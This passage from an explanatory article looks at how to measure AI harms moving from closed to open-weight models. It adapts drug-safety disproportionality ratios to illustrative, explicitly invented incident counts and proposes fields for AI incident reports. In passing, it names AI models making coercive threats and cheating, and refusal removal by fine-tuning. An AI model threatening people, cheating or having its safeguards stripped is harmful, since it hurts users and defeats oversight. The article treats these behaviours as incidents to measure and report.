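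Gateway figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from Anthropic directly, so they may overstate the open-weight share of all AI use, even though they exclude downloaded models. Lambert, who runs a dashboard that combines many sources, calls measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The best recent evidence puts the open-weight share on one large gateway between about a third and a little over half, but the share across all AI use is unknown.

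### What drug-safety monitoring offers

Drug regulators often have the same problem with reports of side effects. One method they use is disproportionality analysis. It asks whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation could compare coercion with other incidents in open-weight and closed models. These numbers are invented:

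| | Coercion | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | a = 12 | b = 88 |
| Closed models | c = 30 | d = 970 |

The proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here, coercion makes up 12% of the open-weight reports and 3% of the closed ones, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (a × d) / (b × c), or about 4.4. Under a common rule in drug safety, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three reports and a statistical test suggests chance is unlikely to explain it.

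The advantage of this calculation is that underreporting cancels out if it affects every kind of incident equally. If people reported only half as many open-weight incidents of every kind, *a* would fall to 6 and *b* to 44, but coercion would still make up 12%. The calculation also doesn't require usage figures, so it could help regulators notice that a particular open-weight model produces an unusual number of threats even if they don't know how many people run it.

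But the ratio cannot show which group causes more harm, and a large movement of harm could leave it unchanged. If open-weight models began to cause twice as many incidents of every kind, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay at 4.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to coercion. Suppose closed developers find and report another 1,000 cases of cheating. Coercion then makes up 1.5% of their reports, and the ratio doubles to 8, although the number of coercion cases hasn't changed. Uneven reporting also distorts the ratio. If journalists cover almost every threat by closed models but ignore their smaller mistakes, closed models will look more coercive than they are.

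To detect displacement, it may be more useful to compare two kinds of incident involving unscreened models. Suppose a developer of closed models starts refusing more requests related to fraud but does nothing about invented legal citations. Among recorded incidents involving open-weight models, fraud cases rise from 20 before the change to 30 after it, while false citation cases stay at 40. Fraud has increased by half relative to false citations, as it would if fraudsters had moved to open-weight models. A general rise in the use of these models, or in the reporting of incidents involving them, would have increased both numbers by about the same proportion.

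Researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a new open-weight model that is especially good at imitating voices. They would also need more than 20 or 30 cases in which someone had identified the model, because an increase based on so few could easily be due to chance. Drug regulators treat such results as a reason to investigate, and AI researchers should do the same.

### What an incident report should contain

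Better reports would remove some of this guesswork. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), published by the OECD, proposes 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory. These cover the title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, as is the organization that developed or deployed it. A report could therefore meet the framework's requirements without the information needed to compare models.

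The framework does have an optional field for usage rights, which includes open-source licenses, and another for how widely people use the system. It has no separate field for modification, access route or whether the incident happened during testing. Five fields would help most with displacement:

| Field | What it should record |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model, including the one behind a branded chatbot or agent |
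| Modification | None, fine-tuning, refusal removal or unknown |
| Access route | The developer's service, another host, the user's own machine, a reseller or a stolen key |
| Stage of deployment | Testing, internal use or public use |
| Exposure | Agent-hours, tasks or another measure of use over the same period |

The modification and access fields would let researchers distinguish a model used as downloaded from a fine-tuned one, and a closed model's customer from someone using a stolen key. The stage field would keep them from counting incidents in testing as evidence that users had moved to open-weight or fine-tuned models. Recording how the reporter identified the model would also help, since a company's logs are much better evidence than a scammer's advertisement.

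Exposure is the hardest to collect, because a victim cannot know how many people used the same model safely. Developers, hosting services and gateways could publish monthly usage totals for each model, with separate figures for customized versions. For models that people run locally, even a rough survey estimate would be better than assuming all models are equally popular.

Incident report forms should accept "unknown" as an answer. A person who loses money to a fake video usually doesn't know which model produced it, and may give up if the form requires them to name one. Databases should also publish how often people choose "unknown". Closed developers will fill in the details more often because they have logs, so ignoring the unknown cases would make the statistics less reliable.
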